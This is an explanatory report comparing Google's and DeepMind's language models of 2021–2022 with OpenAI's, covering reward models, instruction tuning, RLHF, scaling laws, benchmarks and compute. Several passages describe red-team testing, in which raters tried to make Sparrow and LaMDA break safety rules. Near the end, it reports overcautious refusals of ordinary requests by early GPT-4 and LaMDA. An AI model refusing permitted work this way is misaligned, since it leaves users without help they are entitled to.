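LaMDA and InstructGPT both depended on a network trained to predict human ratings. Evans points out that LaMDA's classifier is "like a reward model". OpenAI used its reward model to adjust the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring answers became more likely. Google mainly used its classifier to choose between replies LaMDA had already written, and never optimised LaMDA against a reward.

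The ratings affected LaMDA's parameters in one indirect way. Google ran the classifier over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data, kept the 800,000 that scored as safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and fine-tuned LaMDA to write similar replies. Most of those turns were forum posts written by people, so LaMDA learned to imitate the better parts of online conversation. RLHF instead rewards a model for its own answers to users' requests, which can differ from anything in the training data.

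Choosing between candidates works well only if at least one is good. If each candidate independently has probability p of being good, the chance of getting at least one good candidate out of n is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 16 candidates, that is about 56% when p is one in 20 and about 8% when p is one in 200, and the classifier must still recognize the good one. For small talk, p is high because forums are full of it. For a request such as a polite letter to a landlord, a model trained to sound like a forum may seldom write what the user wants. RLHF raises p. It also needs only one draw per answer, whereas a service that filters has to generate several candidates for every message.

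With its method, Google could change the safety threshold or the ranking weights for a particular product without more training. The method also avoided the damage that RLHF had done to some of GPT-3's other skills. A flaw in the classifier could make LaMDA pick a bad candidate, but it could not train the whole network to produce bad ones.

OpenAI's contractors ranked whole answers to customers' requests from best to worst, while Google's raters answered yes or no questions about particular qualities. Two replies that were both sensible, specific and interesting therefore got the same labels even if one was much more helpful. Google's crowdworkers corrected facts, but they did not write example answers for the wide range of tasks that OpenAI's contractors covered. LaMDA was fine-tuned only on chat, which made up just 8.4% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues classified.

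These differences suggest that in January 2022 LaMDA was closer to ChatGPT in conversation than in carrying out tasks. InstructGPT, OpenAI's assistant at the time, had the opposite emphasis, because chat was only a small part of its training data. Evans thought LaMDA's transcripts were impressive but felt similar in quality to InstructGPT's work on related tasks. He also asked InstructGPT one of the paper's trick questions, when the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin landed on the Moon, and it gave a date in April 1961. LaMDA had correctly replied that there was no evidence he ever did, though a few turns later it claimed that he brought back Moon rocks. Evans called his notes rough and made only a quick check, but he is one of the few outsiders who compared the two at the time.

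To build an instruction-following version, Google would have needed people to write and rank answers to many more kinds of request. The base model already had some skill at such tasks, and fine-tuning took little compute. Collecting the data would probably have taken months, judging by the size of the datasets Google had already gathered. Google would also have needed to know what users wanted, and it had no public service to learn this from.

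### The limits Google admitted

Thoppilan and colleagues did not present LaMDA as ready for release. They described their work as "just a recipe for generating 'LaMDAs'", not the final version, and said Google could eventually use it to make versions for particular products.

The LaMDA paper lists several faults in the model's conversation. LaMDA sometimes repeatedly promised to answer a question later, tried to end the conversation too early or made up details about the user. Its progress on factual accuracy was limited to simple questions, and complex reasoning remained unsolved. Some of the replies the paper presents as improvements were also poor. When someone said they felt depressed, the base model suggested taking a walk, then talking to a friend and finally seeing a psychiatrist. The fine-tuned LaMDA described watching stand-up comedy until you forget about it.

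The evidence behind LaMDA's 95.2% safety score was limited. All the participants were in the United States, and people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented. Google combined very different harms into one score, so a mildly rude reply and a dangerous one could count the same. Thoppilan and colleagues also found that most people trying to provoke LaMDA found common problems rather than rare ones. This is a serious gap for a public chatbot, because a failure that happens once in 100,000 replies would almost never appear in 1,458 test turns but would happen many times a day in a service with millions of users. Google's own results therefore gave it some reason to be cautious about release, although InstructGPT also made up facts and OpenAI was already selling access to it.

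### LaMDA 2

Google announced LaMDA 2 in May 2022, and its chief executive, Pichai (2022), called the model the company's most advanced conversational AI yet. He said that testing by thousands of Google employees had significantly improved LaMDA's quality and reduced inaccurate or offensive replies. He gave no size, training data or test scores, so there is no way to tell how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from better filters or more fine-tuning.

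Pichai showed LaMDA 2 through AI Test Kitchen, an app with a few narrow demonstrations. In one, the model described an imaginary place the user named, and in another it kept a conversation about dogs. A third broke a goal into a list of smaller tasks, which is closer to what people would later ask of ChatGPT. Pichai described the demonstrations as "quick sketches", not products, and warned that the model might still generate inaccurate, inappropriate or offensive replies. BigDATAwire reported that only Google staff could use the app at that point. SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) dates the first outside access, for small groups in the United States, to 25 August.

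In a post for the app's launch in New Zealand that October, Google (2022) wrote that product experts it had asked to attack the model had found harmful replies that earlier testing missed. LaMDA still produced stereotypes based on gender or cultural background. It also sometimes failed to reply to harmless messages containing certain terms, because it could not reliably tell them from hostile ones. Google added filters for words and phrases that broke its policies, along with methods for keeping the conversation on topic, and wrote that these had minimised the risk but not eliminated it.

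The app also let users mark each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, and Google planned to use the ratings to improve its products. OpenAI had begun collecting prompts from users of an early version of InstructGPT 19 months before Google's app opened to the public. Those users could type any request, while users of Google's app had to choose from three demonstrations, so Google would have learned much less about what people wanted an assistant to do.

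## What did PaLM and DeepMind's models add by late 2022?

ChatGPT combined a strong base model with fine-tuning on instructions and conversations, followed by RLHF. By November 2022, Google and DeepMind had published work on all of these components, and had also found ways to get much better multi-step reasoning out of a base model. But none of PaLM, LaMDA or DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow combined all of ChatGPT's components.

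### PaLM

Google announced PaLM in April 2022. The largest version had 540 billion parameters, about four times as many as LaMDA, and Google also trained versions with 8 billion and 62 billion. The training text contained 780 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) lists the text's sources as filtered web pages, books, Wikipedia, news articles, source code and social media conversations.

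PaLM was a base model, and only Google staff could use it before ChatGPT came out, so outsiders knew it through Google's papers.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind was building its own base models at the same time. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021) introduced Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code. Gopher beat the best earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks for which DeepMind had comparable results. Making the model larger helped most with reading comprehension and fact-checking, and less with logic and mathematics.

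DeepMind also tried to turn Gopher into a chatbot. When the team typed only "What am I thinking?", Gopher produced a first-person account of lying awake at 12:37 am after a dream. The team then put a description of a polite assistant and the start of a conversation in front of the user's message. With that prompt, Gopher talked about cell biology for several turns and gave a correct Wikipedia link, though it wrongly called all single-celled organisms prokaryotes. In another conversation, it named the wrong winner of the 2021 Women's US Open, denied that South America has any French-speaking territory, said e^(iπ) + 1 equals 2, and answered "No" when asked whether it was uncertain about any of this.

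The team next fine-tuned Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue from the web. Raters compared this version with the prompted one 1,400 times and preferred each half the time. The result surprised Rae and colleagues, who called it an initial finding from a small study. It suggests that a large model gains little from further training on online conversation.

Gopher had cost a great deal of compute, and DeepMind wanted to know whether it had spent that compute well. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 smaller models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the final loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

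L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute for N parameters and D tokens is C ≈ 6 × N × D. With C fixed, a larger model has to train on less text, and the best choice of N and D balances the two terms.

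Earlier research had recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. In practice this means about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher.

DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla on the same compute budget as Gopher:

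| | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | 6 × N × D | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.6% |

MMLU is a set of exam-style questions in 57 academic subjects. Forecasters had expected the best score to be 63.4% in June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that in March 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues caution that they had only two comparable training runs at this scale. Chinchilla was also trained on four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include some test material, though the researchers considered this less of a concern for MMLU than for tests of text prediction.

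By this rule, PaLM was much too large for its data, with only 1.4 tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula becomes C ≈ 120 × N². PaLM's training compute, about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, was enough to train a model of about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. That model should have had a lower loss and needed a little over a quarter of the compute to run. DeepMind published the Chinchilla result days before Google announced PaLM, too late to change PaLM's design.

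The cost of running a model matters for a public chatbot, which has to answer millions of people. The 20-token rule leaves this cost out. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, it gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers later used far more training tokens than the rule suggests. Meta reportedly trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion, more than ten times the suggested number, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). Chinchilla already had only about an eighth of PaLM's parameters, so DeepMind had a strong base model that was fairly cheap to run.

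### FLAN and Flan-PaLM

Google's work on instruction tuning began before PaLM. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, September 2021) describes FLAN, a version of LaMDA's 137-billion-parameter base model fine-tuned on 62 public research datasets. The researchers wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. A translation pair, for example, became a request to translate a sentence into French, followed by the French sentence. Some templates reversed the task, so a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative also produced requests to write a review. The tuning took about 60 hours on 128 TPU cores.

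Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general or only to do the 62 tasks. They sorted the datasets into 12 groups by type and tested each group on a version of FLAN trained without any of that group's datasets. FLAN still did better than the untuned model on most tests, and without worked examples it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Training on the same data without the instructions produced much smaller gains on new tasks, so the instructions themselves mattered.

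The benefit also depended on model size. Tuning improved the 68-billion and 137-billion-parameter models on new kinds of task but made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that the small models used up their capacity learning the training tasks. Instruction tuning of this kind was therefore worth doing only with a large base model, which Google had.

Google published FLAN four months before OpenAI announced InstructGPT. But OpenAI had been offering an early instruction-following model to its API customers since January 2021, eight months before FLAN. FLAN's data also did little to improve the open-ended writing that OpenAI's customers often wanted. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 tuned on this data handled those customers' requests only about as well as plain GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt.

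In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Google instruction-tuned PaLM, its largest base model, on a much larger collection of tasks than it had used for FLAN. The result, Flan-PaLM, had no RLHF, and its tuning examples still came mainly from research datasets, so it probably shared some of FLAN's weakness at open-ended writing.

### Chain-of-thought prompting, self-consistency and Minerva

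Base models were poor at problems that take several steps, such as arithmetic word problems. In 2022, Google researchers found that they could improve the results a lot without further training by using chain-of-thought prompting. They showed the model a few worked examples that wrote out the reasoning before the answer, and the model then did the same with new questions. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a car park has 3 cars and 2 more arrive. A model that answers directly writes "5", while a model given chain-of-thought prompting first writes that there are 3 cars, that 2 more arrive, and that 3 + 2 = 5.

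PaLM solved 56.5% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K when it wrote out its reasoning once for each. Wang and colleagues raised this to 74.4% with a method they called self-consistency. They had PaLM answer each question 40 times with some randomness and took the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning.

Voting helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and usually only one right answer. Suppose a model gets a question right in 40% of attempts, and no single wrong answer turns up more than 10% of the time. A single attempt will probably be wrong, but in 40 attempts the right answer should appear about 16 times and any wrong one at most about four times, so the vote nearly always picks the right one. Voting usually fails if the model repeats one mistake too often, for example if half the attempts end in the same wrong answer.

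Self-consistency needed no extra training or human ratings, and it helped larger models more. LaMDA's score on the same questions rose only from 17.1% to 27.7%. The method also worked on other companies' models. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 gained the same 17.9 points as PaLM, so publishing the method gave Google no lasting advantage. It was of limited use to a chatbot because running a model 40 times takes about 40 times as much computation, and voting works only when answers can be compared, which rules out open-ended tasks such as drafting an email.

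Google improved PaLM's mathematics by training it further on scientific preprints and on web pages containing mathematics. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the resulting model, Minerva, in June. Web-cleaning programs often strip out formulas, so the team processed the pages in a way that kept the formulas intact. The table shows the results on MATH, a set of secondary-school maths problems, on GSM8K and on 272 undergraduate science and maths problems from MIT courses.

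| Model | MATH | MIT courses | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion | 8.8% | 7.1% | 56.5% |
| Minerva, 8 billion | 14.1% | 7.7% | 16.2% |
| Minerva, 540 billion | 33.6% | 17.6% | 58.8% |
| Minerva, 540 billion, with voting | 50.3% | 30.8% | 78.5% |

On MATH, the smallest Minerva beat a PaLM more than 60 times its size, so the right training text mattered more there than model size. On GSM8K, which needs little formal notation, the extra training barely helped the largest model, and almost all of the gain came from voting.

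Lewkowycz and colleagues judged solutions only by their final answers, so some of these successes may rest on faulty reasoning. Google gave Minerva no calculator because it wanted to test what the model could do alone, though LaMDA had been able to use one since at least January 2022. *PAL* (2022), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Inspired Cognition, points out that Minerva's two most common failures were incorrect reasoning and incorrect calculation. The researchers proposed having the model write a short program and letting a computer run it, which removes the arithmetic errors.

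### Sparrow and RLHF

None of Google's models above went through RLHF. DeepMind used it on Sparrow, a chatbot for answering factual questions. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) described Sparrow that September. Sparrow is the closest of these systems to ChatGPT in method.

DeepMind started with Chinchilla and a hand-written prompt that showed good behaviour in a conversation. The prompted model could also query Google Search and read one short passage from the results. DeepMind then asked paid raters to do two kinds of task.

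In the first, raters read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several replies. Usually two of the replies came with a passage of evidence from the web and two did not, so each choice also showed whether searching had been worthwhile. In the second, each rater received one of DeepMind's 23 rules and tried to get the chatbot to break it. The rules included "Do not make statements which are threatening" and bans on giving financial advice or claiming to have feelings.

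Asking about one rule at a time made the raters more consistent. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific rule, compared with 0.37 when DeepMind asked only whether the chatbot had been harmful. Asking about specific rules also led raters to look for problems they would otherwise have missed, such as financial advice.

DeepMind used these ratings to train one reward model to predict which reply people would prefer and another to predict whether a reply broke a given rule. It then trained Sparrow with reinforcement learning to score well on both. Training on preferences alone had made people like the answers more, but the chatbot had also broken more rules. Sparrow generated both sides of the practice conversations, which started from real questions, earlier chats with raters, or hostile questions generated by Chinchilla. DeepMind penalised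 the model for drifting too far from its starting point, as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT.

Like LaMDA, Sparrow wrote several replies to each message and chose among them. It wrote four without evidence and four with it, and ranked them by this score:

score = e^r / (e^r + e^a) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the reply's predicted preference score, a is the average preference score, and each p is the predicted probability that the reply follows one of the n rules. The formula is more lenient than LaMDA's safety filter, which dropped unsafe candidates outright. Suppose there are 23 rules, and a reply has a 10% chance of following one and is certain to follow the rest. The second part of the score is then 0.1^(1/23), or about 0.90. If the reply's preference score is one point above average (r = a + 1), its overall score is about 0.66, which is higher than the 0.50 for an average reply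 that is certain to follow every rule.

Raters judged that 78% of the factual answers Sparrow gave with evidence were plausible and supported by that evidence, compared with 61% for a prompted Chinchilla that always searched. People who deliberately tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind also checked 100 ordinary conversations themselves and rated around 80% of Sparrow's factual answers true or mostly true, though they admit that wrong answers are not hard to find.

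The 8% is an average over rules, and training did not reduce stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect this is because Sparrow found web pages that supported such answers, and because they had collected less data on these rules to protect raters' well-being. Reinforcement learning also made some biases worse. On one test of stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions, the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, largely because Sparrow became less likely to answer that it did not know.

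DeepMind presented Sparrow as research and wrote that its rules would have to be expanded substantially before real-world use. Sparrow was also a narrower assistant than ChatGPT. Raters mostly asked it factual questions, so its training included little letter writing, text editing or programming.

### Which model had what

The table compares the four closest systems.

| System | Parameters | Tuned on instructions | RLHF | Main use |
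|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | No | No, a classifier chose between replies | Open-ended conversation |
| Flan-PaLM | 540 billion | Yes, mainly from research datasets | No | Tests of knowledge and reasoning |
| Sparrow | 70 billion | No | Yes | Factual questions in conversation |
| ChatGPT | Not published | Yes, largely from customers' requests | Yes | Any request in conversation |

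Google's and DeepMind's papers on these systems don't describe an assistant of PaLM's size trained with RLHF, though either company may have built one privately or reported one elsewhere. The nearest public example is GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that was larger than Sparrow and Chinchilla and was also trained with RLHF. It answered single questions with quotations from sources and could not handle follow-up questions.

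Applying RLHF to PaLM would have been more an engineering problem than a scientific one. RLHF requires holding the model, a frozen copy of the original and the reward models in memory together. DeepMind reduced the memory needed by training only the top 16 of Chinchilla's 80 layers and sharing the other 64 between all the copies, which let it run five models at once. The extra compute would have been small for Google, since OpenAI's tuning had needed less than 2% of the compute used for pre-training.

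Human data would have been harder to get. DeepMind's raters had mostly judged factual answers, so Sparrow's data, like LaMDA's, covered only a small part of what users ask an assistant to do.

Organisation probably mattered too, though the only evidence is who wrote which paper. Within Google Research, the same people worked on several ingredients. Jason Wei and Quoc Le co-wrote both the FLAN and self-consistency papers, and Aakanksha Chowdhery, first author of the PaLM paper, also worked on self-consistency. Sparrow's authors were all at DeepMind. Ideas still passed between the two companies. DeepMind used a version of instruction tuning to train Sparrow's rule model and cited FLAN for it. Sparrow could read only one search result at a time, and Glaese and colleagues named Minerva's step-by-step reasoning as one way to overcome this limit, but left that for later work.

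## How did Google's models score against OpenAI's?

By late 2022 both companies had strong base models, but they rarely tested them against each other under the same conditions. Google or OpenAI ran most of the existing comparisons. Every system below existed in some form by November 2022, but researchers tested some of them later, and a few in updated versions.

### The same questions with the same prompts

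Wang and colleagues at Google ran the fairest comparison between the two companies' base models. They tested self-consistency, the method of taking the most common of many answers, on Google's models and two of OpenAI's. They gave every model the same worked examples, eight for the arithmetic tasks, and did no extra training.

The two OpenAI models, code-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002, were part of Codex, OpenAI's line of models for writing computer code. OpenAI opened Codex to some API customers in August 2021 and added code-davinci-002 in the spring of 2022. It later described code-davinci-002 as the base model of the GPT-3.5 series, which makes it the public model most closely related to the one behind ChatGPT.

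The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right. SVAMP, like GSM8K, is a set of arithmetic word problems. StrategyQA questions take several steps of reasoning but have yes/no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The ARC challenge set has multiple-choice science questions from school exams.

| Task | LaMDA, 137 billion (Google, 2021) | code-davinci-001 (OpenAI, 2021) | PaLM, 540 billion (Google, April 2022) | code-davinci-002 (OpenAI, spring 2022) |
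|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 17.1 | 14.6 | 56.5 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K, vote over 40 answers | 27.7 | 23.4 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| SVAMP | 38.9 | 39.8 | 79.0 | 75.8 |
| StrategyQA | 65.4 | 56.7 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| ARC challenge set | 55.1 | 43.1 | 85.2 | 83.6 |

The models fall into two pairs, Google's PaLM with OpenAI's code-davinci-002 and LaMDA with code-davinci-001, and scores differed much more between the pairs than between the companies. Wang and colleagues tested them on 12 tasks. When each model gave one answer per question, PaLM beat code-davinci-002 on five tasks, lost on six and tied on one. LaMDA beat code-davinci-001 on seven and lost on five, all of them arithmetic. Its biggest leads, of 9 to 12 points, were on common sense and school science questions.

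Small differences in such tables mean little. PaLM scored 56.5% on GSM8K here, but *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, by another Google team (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022), reports 54.9% for PaLM when tested with worked examples. PaLM trails code-davinci-002 by 3.6 points, only about twice that 1.6-point difference, so I would call the two models level on this test.

Google ran the comparison and wrote the prompts, which could have favoured its own models. But it reported that OpenAI's model won on several tasks, including the best-known one. Outsiders with access to OpenAI's API could have rerun the tests of that model, but not those of LaMDA and PaLM.

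In 2021, OpenAI achieved its best result on GSM8K, 55%, by fine-tuning GPT-3 on 7,500 example problems and training a second network of the same size to check the answers. A few months later, PaLM did slightly better with eight worked examples in its prompt.

### Knowledge, reading and code

OpenAI made a broader comparison in its GPT-4 report of March 2023, listing its own scores next to the best it could find from other developers. The Google figures therefore come from Google's papers. The table leaves out one test on which the best outside model was Meta's. All figures are percentages except those for DROP, which is scored out of 100 with partial credit.

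| Test | GPT-3.5 | Best Google language model without task-specific tuning | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 70.0 | 70.7 (U-PaLM) | 86.4 |
| ARC challenge set (school science) | 85.2 | 85.2 (PaLM) | 96.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 81.6 | 85.1 (PaLM) | 87.5 |
| DROP (reading comprehension with arithmetic) | 64.1 | 70.8 (PaLM) | 80.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 57.1 | 58.8 (Minerva) | 92.0 |
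| HumanEval (writing Python functions) | 48.1 | 26.2 (PaLM) | 67.0 |

Tay and colleagues made U-PaLM by continuing PaLM's pre-training. They blanked out parts of its original training text and had the model fill them in. This took five days on 512 chips and added 0.16% to the number of tokens PaLM had trained on.

Google's models matched or beat GPT-3.5 on every test in the table except coding, where GPT-3.5 solved nearly twice as many problems as PaLM. That was a serious weakness, because programming became one of the main things people wanted from an assistant. PaLM was also trained on source code, so the gap probably reflects how much code each company used and how it trained on it.

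The test conditions differed. On DROP, for instance, PaLM got one worked example and OpenAI's models got three. The extra examples should have helped OpenAI, so Google's lead there is probably real.

Google also got higher scores from models it had tuned further. Flan-PaLM got 75.2% on MMLU, five points above GPT-3.5. On GSM8K, a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla reached 87.3% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths problems. That score was much closer to GPT-4's 92.0% than any other in the comparison, but because the model was specialised for maths, it is weak evidence of how the model would have done as a general assistant.

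### GPT-4 was already trained

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 but had finished training it in August 2022, three months before releasing ChatGPT. The table gives scores for the base model, before RLHF. Unless the base model changed after August, the scores show how capable a model OpenAI already had when ChatGPT came out.

On that evidence, OpenAI's models were well ahead of any Google had published. GPT-4 beat the best Google base model by 16 points on MMLU and 33 on GSM8K, and scored two and a half times as high as PaLM on HumanEval. On a simulated American bar exam, the tuned GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 was in the bottom 10%.

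OpenAI included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's pre-training text, which probably raised its score on that test, although the test questions were separate. OpenAI also checked the training text for questions from other tests, and discarded its results on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, after finding some of them there.

OpenAI kept improving GPT-4 until its launch in March 2023, partly by using data from ChatGPT to make it invent fewer facts. So the launch version's scores for accuracy or helpfulness don't show how well GPT-4 would have scored in August 2022.

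### A test of reasoning about other minds

Google's models did surprisingly well in a later study by researchers from Google, Johns Hopkins University and the University of Oxford. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy et al., 2024) tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. The researchers counted how many mental states each question involved. "I think you believe that she knows" has three, so it is a third-order statement.

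The researchers wrote seven short stories about social situations and 140 true-or-false statements, 20 per story. Half the statements were about what characters thought or felt, from the second order up to the sixth. The other half were plain facts from the story, included to check whether the reader had followed it. They kept the test offline, so the models could not have seen it in training.

For each statement, the researchers added up the probability the model assigned to "True", "true" and "TRUE", did the same for "false", and took the larger total as the model's answer instead of having it write one. They presented each statement in four ways, varying the prompt and whether the question said "true or false" or "false or true". That produced 280 answers per model on theory of mind and 280 on facts.

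| Percentage correct | LaMDA (35 billion) | PaLM | Flan-PaLM | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 50 | 59 | 84 | 52 | 89 | 90 |
| Facts in the story | 50 | 60 | 94 | 63 | 94 | 98 |

The human figures come from 29,259 people in the UK, each of whom judged one statement. The researchers used the majority's answer to each statement, so the 90% is probably higher than a typical person would score.

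GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM did not differ significantly on theory of mind. GPT-4 got 248 of the 280 answers right and Flan-PaLM 236. To test such a gap, statisticians look only at the answers that one model got right and the other got wrong. If b and c are the numbers of those answers in each model's favour, the test statistic is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Street and colleagues report χ² = 2.63 for the comparison between GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM. GPT-4 gave 12 more correct answers overall, so it must have been right 29 times when Flan-PaLM was wrong, and wrong 17 times when Flan-PaLM was right. A split at least that uneven would come up about 10% of the time if the two models were equally good. The test used only 70 different statements about mental states, so it could easily have missed a real difference of a few points. GPT-4 was clearly better on the hardest statements, getting 93% of the sixth-order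 ones right against Flan-PaLM's 71%.

GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing on theory of mind, and LaMDA answered "true" to every statement, which scored 50% because half of them were true. Neither result is much evidence about the chatbots. The LaMDA tested had 35 billion parameters, about a quarter of the full model's size, and lacked the fine-tuning that made the full model conversational. The GPT-3.5 tested was Turbo Instruct, which was not ChatGPT and which OpenAI released only in September 2023.

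The format greatly affected PaLM's scores. PaLM got only 60% of the plain facts right, even though the story was in its prompt, and a model that could solve more than half of GSM8K should have done better. The model also answered "true" 73% of the time when the question said "true or false" but only 47% when it said "false or true". Flan-PaLM's share barely changed, at 59% and 58%.

Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, so the tuning accounts for the whole jump from 59% to 84%. Street and colleagues suggest that a large model has a potential for theory of mind that fine-tuning brings out. A simpler explanation for at least part of the jump is that tuning taught the model to treat a true-or-false question as something to answer.

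The test dates limit what the study can show about 2022. The researchers tested Google's models in February 2023, although Flan-PaLM had existed since October 2022. They tested GPT-4 in January 2024, when OpenAI had had many more months to tune it. Google also paid for the study and employed most of its authors. Even so, the study is good evidence that, before ChatGPT's release, Google had a model that could answer unfamiliar questions about a text nearly as well as GPT-4 later did.

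### Training compute

Compute gives a rough idea of how much each company had invested in a model. Thoppilan and colleagues give the figures needed to work out LaMDA's. Google used 1,024 chips, each with a top speed of 123 trillion operations a second, and got 56.5% of that speed in practice. Training took 57.7 days, or about 5 million seconds:

1,024 × (123 × 10¹²) × 0.565 × (57.7 × 86,400) ≈ 3.55 × 10²³ operations

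One figure for LaMDA's training compute is about 3.55 × 10²³ operations, 13% more than GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³. But *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 5.54 × 10²³ for LaMDA, about 1.8 times GPT-3's figure. The higher figure matches the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, with 137 billion parameters and 674 billion tokens. By the same formula, the lower figure implies about 430 billion tokens. Either way, LaMDA seems to have trained on no more than a quarter of the 2.8 trillion tokens Google had collected for it.

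Training PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, eight times as many as GPT-3. OpenAI published no figure for GPT-3.5 and withheld GPT-4's, citing competition and safety. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, roughly eight times as many as PaLM, but the estimate relies partly on leaked details and could be well off.

The table lists compute alongside the MMLU scores reported by Tay and colleagues and by OpenAI. Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU, and human raters averaged 34.5%.

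| Model | Developer | Training compute (operations) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 3.1 × 10²³ | 43.9% |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 5.0 × 10²³ | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.6% |
| PaLM | Google | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | Not published | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Not published, perhaps 2 × 10²⁵ | 86.4% |

More compute did not always lead to a much better score. Chinchilla used less than twice GPT-3's compute and scored 24 points higher, while PaLM used more than four times Chinchilla's compute and gained less than two points. PaLM's extra compute helped more with recalling facts. Without worked examples, PaLM answered 77% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia test, correctly, and Chinchilla answered 67%.

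Google also knew by October 2022 that it could have got better results from the compute it used to train PaLM. Tay and colleagues took a copy of PaLM from less than halfway through its training, gave it their short extra round, and found it did about as well as the finished PaLM on more than 20 language tasks. They also thought PaLM would have kept improving with more text.

### How the base models compare

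In November 2022, Google's best base model, PaLM, was about as good as the one ChatGPT was built on. PaLM was better at reading comprehension, roughly equal on exam knowledge and school maths, and much worse at writing code. The two companies had also been about even a generation earlier, when LaMDA and the first Codex models each beat the other on some tests.

OpenAI's best base model, GPT-4, was finished and clearly better than anything Google had published. This comparison is slightly unfair to Google, because it sets a secret OpenAI model against Google's published ones, and Google may have had unpublished models of its own. But the gap was large, and if Google had had a model as good as GPT-4 in 2022, it would be hard to explain why the models it released in the first half of 2023 were weaker.

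Google had built a model comparable to GPT-3.5 by April 2022, and did not need OpenAI's research to do it. By that August, Google's best model was probably behind OpenAI's.

### How the assistants compare

None of the tests above covered what most people use a chatbot for. A model can score 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and still write a poor cover letter, lose track of a conversation or lecture the user.

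OpenAI ran the closest thing to a test of helpfulness in these sources, but included no Google model. It took 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT and the API, and had people choose between GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts.

Refusals are just as hard to compare. OpenAI found that GPT-4 complied with requests it had banned 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. Google scored LaMDA against a different set of rules, on conversations its own testers had written. An assistant can also refuse too much, which a test of exam knowledge would not measure. For example, an early version of GPT-4 would not say where to buy cheap cigarettes.

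The accuracy scores also don't measure speed or cost. Generating 40 answers and choosing the most common one, or looking up facts before replying as LaMDA did, would have kept users waiting.

There does not seem to be an independent test of LaMDA against ChatGPT as they stood in November 2022. Such a test would have been hard to run because outsiders could use LaMDA only in the narrow demonstrations of AI Test Kitchen. They could make a rough comparison from March 2023, when Google opened Bard, which at first ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, but by then both companies had changed their systems.

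The remaining evidence is indirect, and most of it favours OpenAI. OpenAI's raters much preferred InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 tuned on Google's FLAN data, and LaMDA was often unhelpful even in roles that Google picked. Evans found LaMDA and InstructGPT about equally good in a quick check, but that was ten months before ChatGPT.

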